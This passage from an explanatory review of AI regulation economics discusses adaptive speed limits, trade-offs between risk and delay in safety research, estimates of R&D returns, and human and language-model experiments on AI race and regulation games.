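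A government may also be tempted to change a policy after the firm has acted on it. The paper proves that, if there are only finitely many possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the policies with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace. For example, a tax that discouraged scaling below the limit could become worse than an available alternative as the technology advanced. This result matters for governments that cannot bind their successors.

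The proof requires the technology to be either good or bad, and the firm to know at least as much as the regulator. The firm's payoff must also be an increasing convex function of society's, which means that the firm values gains more, or losses less, than society does. This condition fits a firm that keeps a large share of the benefits or escapes some of the harm. It excludes a firm that moves too slowly because it earns little of what its customers gain, and a speed limit cannot make such a firm go faster.

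The paper's main result concerns only learning, but a speed limit can also allow time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest modeling this by assuming that a harmful technology becomes safe at some rate, which is lower at larger scales. The regulator solves its own planning problem with this possibility included and sets the limit accordingly.

### When nobody knows how well safety research works

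The value of extra time depends on how much safety research achieves in that time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay before it knows how productive that research is. He examines this in a takeoff scenario based on the same group's judgments as his earlier scenario.

At full speed, development takes 18 months, and the government will accept at most 12 months of delay, so development can take no more than 30 months. The hazard from the most advanced system, before any protection, is 57 times the permitted level, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety research, at the productivity Gan assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction about 17 months. At less than 57 percent of that productivity, the work would take more than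 30 months, and no policy could meet both the hazard limit and the delay limit.

Gan also finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then resumes development at its original pace. By then it has enough computing power to keep that pace and still put most of its capacity into safety. At 69 percent productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services and receive nothing for the first 30 months. It is unknown whether any policy works between 57 and 69 percent.

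If the government fixes how laboratories divide their computing power, the productivity of safety research affects the danger but not the arrival date. Under one such rule, laboratories put 7.7 percent of their computing power into capabilities and 25 percent into safety, which delays completion by a year. If the safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer exposed to dangerous systems. If the government instead limits the danger, poor safety research delays completion.

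The choice between these rules therefore depends on whether an unexpected delay or an unexpected danger would do more harm. Gan reports lost services and the chance of catastrophe separately, so a regulator who wanted to rank the rules by welfare would need to put a value on both.

### What past returns to research can measure

Economists have studied some of the uncertain numbers for decades. Bloom and colleagues estimated that R&D by US firms returns about 55 percent a year to society and about 21 percent to the firm doing it. A 2019 update by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, put the ratio of social to private returns at about four to one.

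Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers used a simpler method in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). Suppose each year's research costs 2.7 percent of national income and permanently raises income by 1.8 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the increase is worth 1.8/0.05 = 36 percent of a year's income, or about 13 times what the research cost. The calculation assumes that research causes all growth in income per person and that its benefits arrive at once. After allowing for delays and for other investment, they still found it difficult to get an average return below 4 to 1.

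These estimates help an analyst decide how much to add for customers and other firms, but they help less in deciding whether a mandate is worthwhile. If society gains twice as much as developers in every case, all the payoffs in the first example double, and a mandate that costs nothing to enforce is still better only when the high risk is more than 47 percent likely. An enforcement cost of 5 is now smaller relative to the other payoffs, so the break-even probability falls from 60 to 53 percent.

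An average return also mixes research that would have happened anyway with research that happens sooner because of a race. If a regulation delays a discovery by a year, society loses a year of its benefits, which can be far less than the full return on the research. We can't tell from the average how long a rule would delay the discovery, or whether the extra effort in a race does more than make the discovery happen sooner.

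Past returns are even less informative about disasters that have not happened. Suppose projects of some kind cost 1 each, and each has a 99 percent chance of returning 4 and a 1 percent chance of causing 1,000 in damage. The average result is a loss of about 6 before subtracting the cost. Yet someone who examined 50 such projects would have a 60 percent chance of finding no disaster and concluding that every project returned four times its cost.

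### Experiments with people

Researchers can test in the laboratory whether people behave as a race model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reviews earlier experiments on contests, in which people often took more risk when risk improved their relative performance, when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the prize. The results also varied with the rules of the contest and with participants' earlier wins and losses.

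In the AI race experiment, two participants who were always safe would each have an expected payoff of 59 over an average game of nine rounds, while two who were always unsafe would each have an expected payoff of 68 × (1 − p), where p is the maximum risk.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 |

Safety gives the participants a higher combined payoff once the risk exceeds about 13 percent. This threshold is well below the 33 percent in Han and colleagues' short race, even though unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast in both. In the experiment, speed determines who wins the prize but does not end the game sooner, so when both players are unsafe, their only gain is the higher payoff from each round.

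Participants often chose the unsafe option at every level of risk, including 90 percent. The researchers analysed 2,888 decisions made after the first round. When a participant was level with a rival and had just chosen safely, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. Participants' own previous moves predicted their next move much less well.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is more fragile than the paper's title suggests, and it comes from another exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first choices. When a participant had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that a lead instead slightly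 raised the odds of another unsafe move.

The lack of a significant difference between risks of 60 and 90 percent may matter more to a regulator. Han and colleagues' model predicts that developers in a short race become safe above 78 percent, so a mandate would bring no benefit above that level. If developers stayed unsafe at 90 percent, each would get 7.65 without regulation. Adding that case to the first example, with enforcement at 5, raises the largest regret of no regulation from 15.4 to 38.35. The mandate's largest regret is still 22.85, so minimax regret now favours the mandate. Uncertainty about how developers will behave can therefore change the choice as much as uncertainty about the risk.

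### Experiments with language models

Language models offer a cheaper way to run such games. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi and colleagues had three copies of a language model play a user, a developer and a regulator. They ran the game with GPT-4o and with Mistral Large. Newer models have since overtaken both. The players could not communicate and had no assigned personality in the main tests.

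If the user adopts the product, the developer earns 4. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and a strict regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. Under a strict regulator, the developer therefore gets 3.5 if it is safe and 2.5 if it cuts corners. Under a lenient one, it gets 3.5 if it is safe and 4 if it cuts corners. The regulator also earns 4 from adoption, and being strict costs it either 0.5 or 5. If users adopt regardless of what the regulator does, the regulator has little reason to be strict unless it earns a large enough reward for catching offenders. If users adopt only under a strict regulator, the regulator earns 3.5 by being strict at the lower cost and nothing by being lenient.

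The two models responded to this conditional trust in opposite ways when they played the game once. GPT-4o's players became more trusting and more compliant at both costs. With Mistral Large, users mostly refused the product, developers were unsafe and regulators were lenient. At the lower cost, full compliance is worth 4 to the user and 3.5 to the developer, minus 0.5 for enforcement, for a total of 7. The outcome that Mistral Large's players favoured is worth zero. An analyst using these simulations could therefore rate the same policy at 7 or at zero, depending on the model.

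Playing ten rounds changed the results again. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while Mistral Large's players became less cooperative at first and then recovered. When Buscemi and colleagues gave the players personalities, such as a cautious user or an aggressive developer, the result for both models was mostly distrust and non-compliance in the one setting tested. *Media and responsible AI governance* also runs its game with language models and compares the results with game theory's predictions.

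Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models combine the payoffs with attitudes absorbed from their training data, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about real companies from the results. The simulations may be more useful for predicting what AI agents would do if companies or regulators delegated such decisions to them. Like the experiment with people, they test predictions about conduct and provide no evidence about welfare weights. A player's choice may show what a developer would risk for a prize, but an analyst still has to decide how much a bystander's loss should count.
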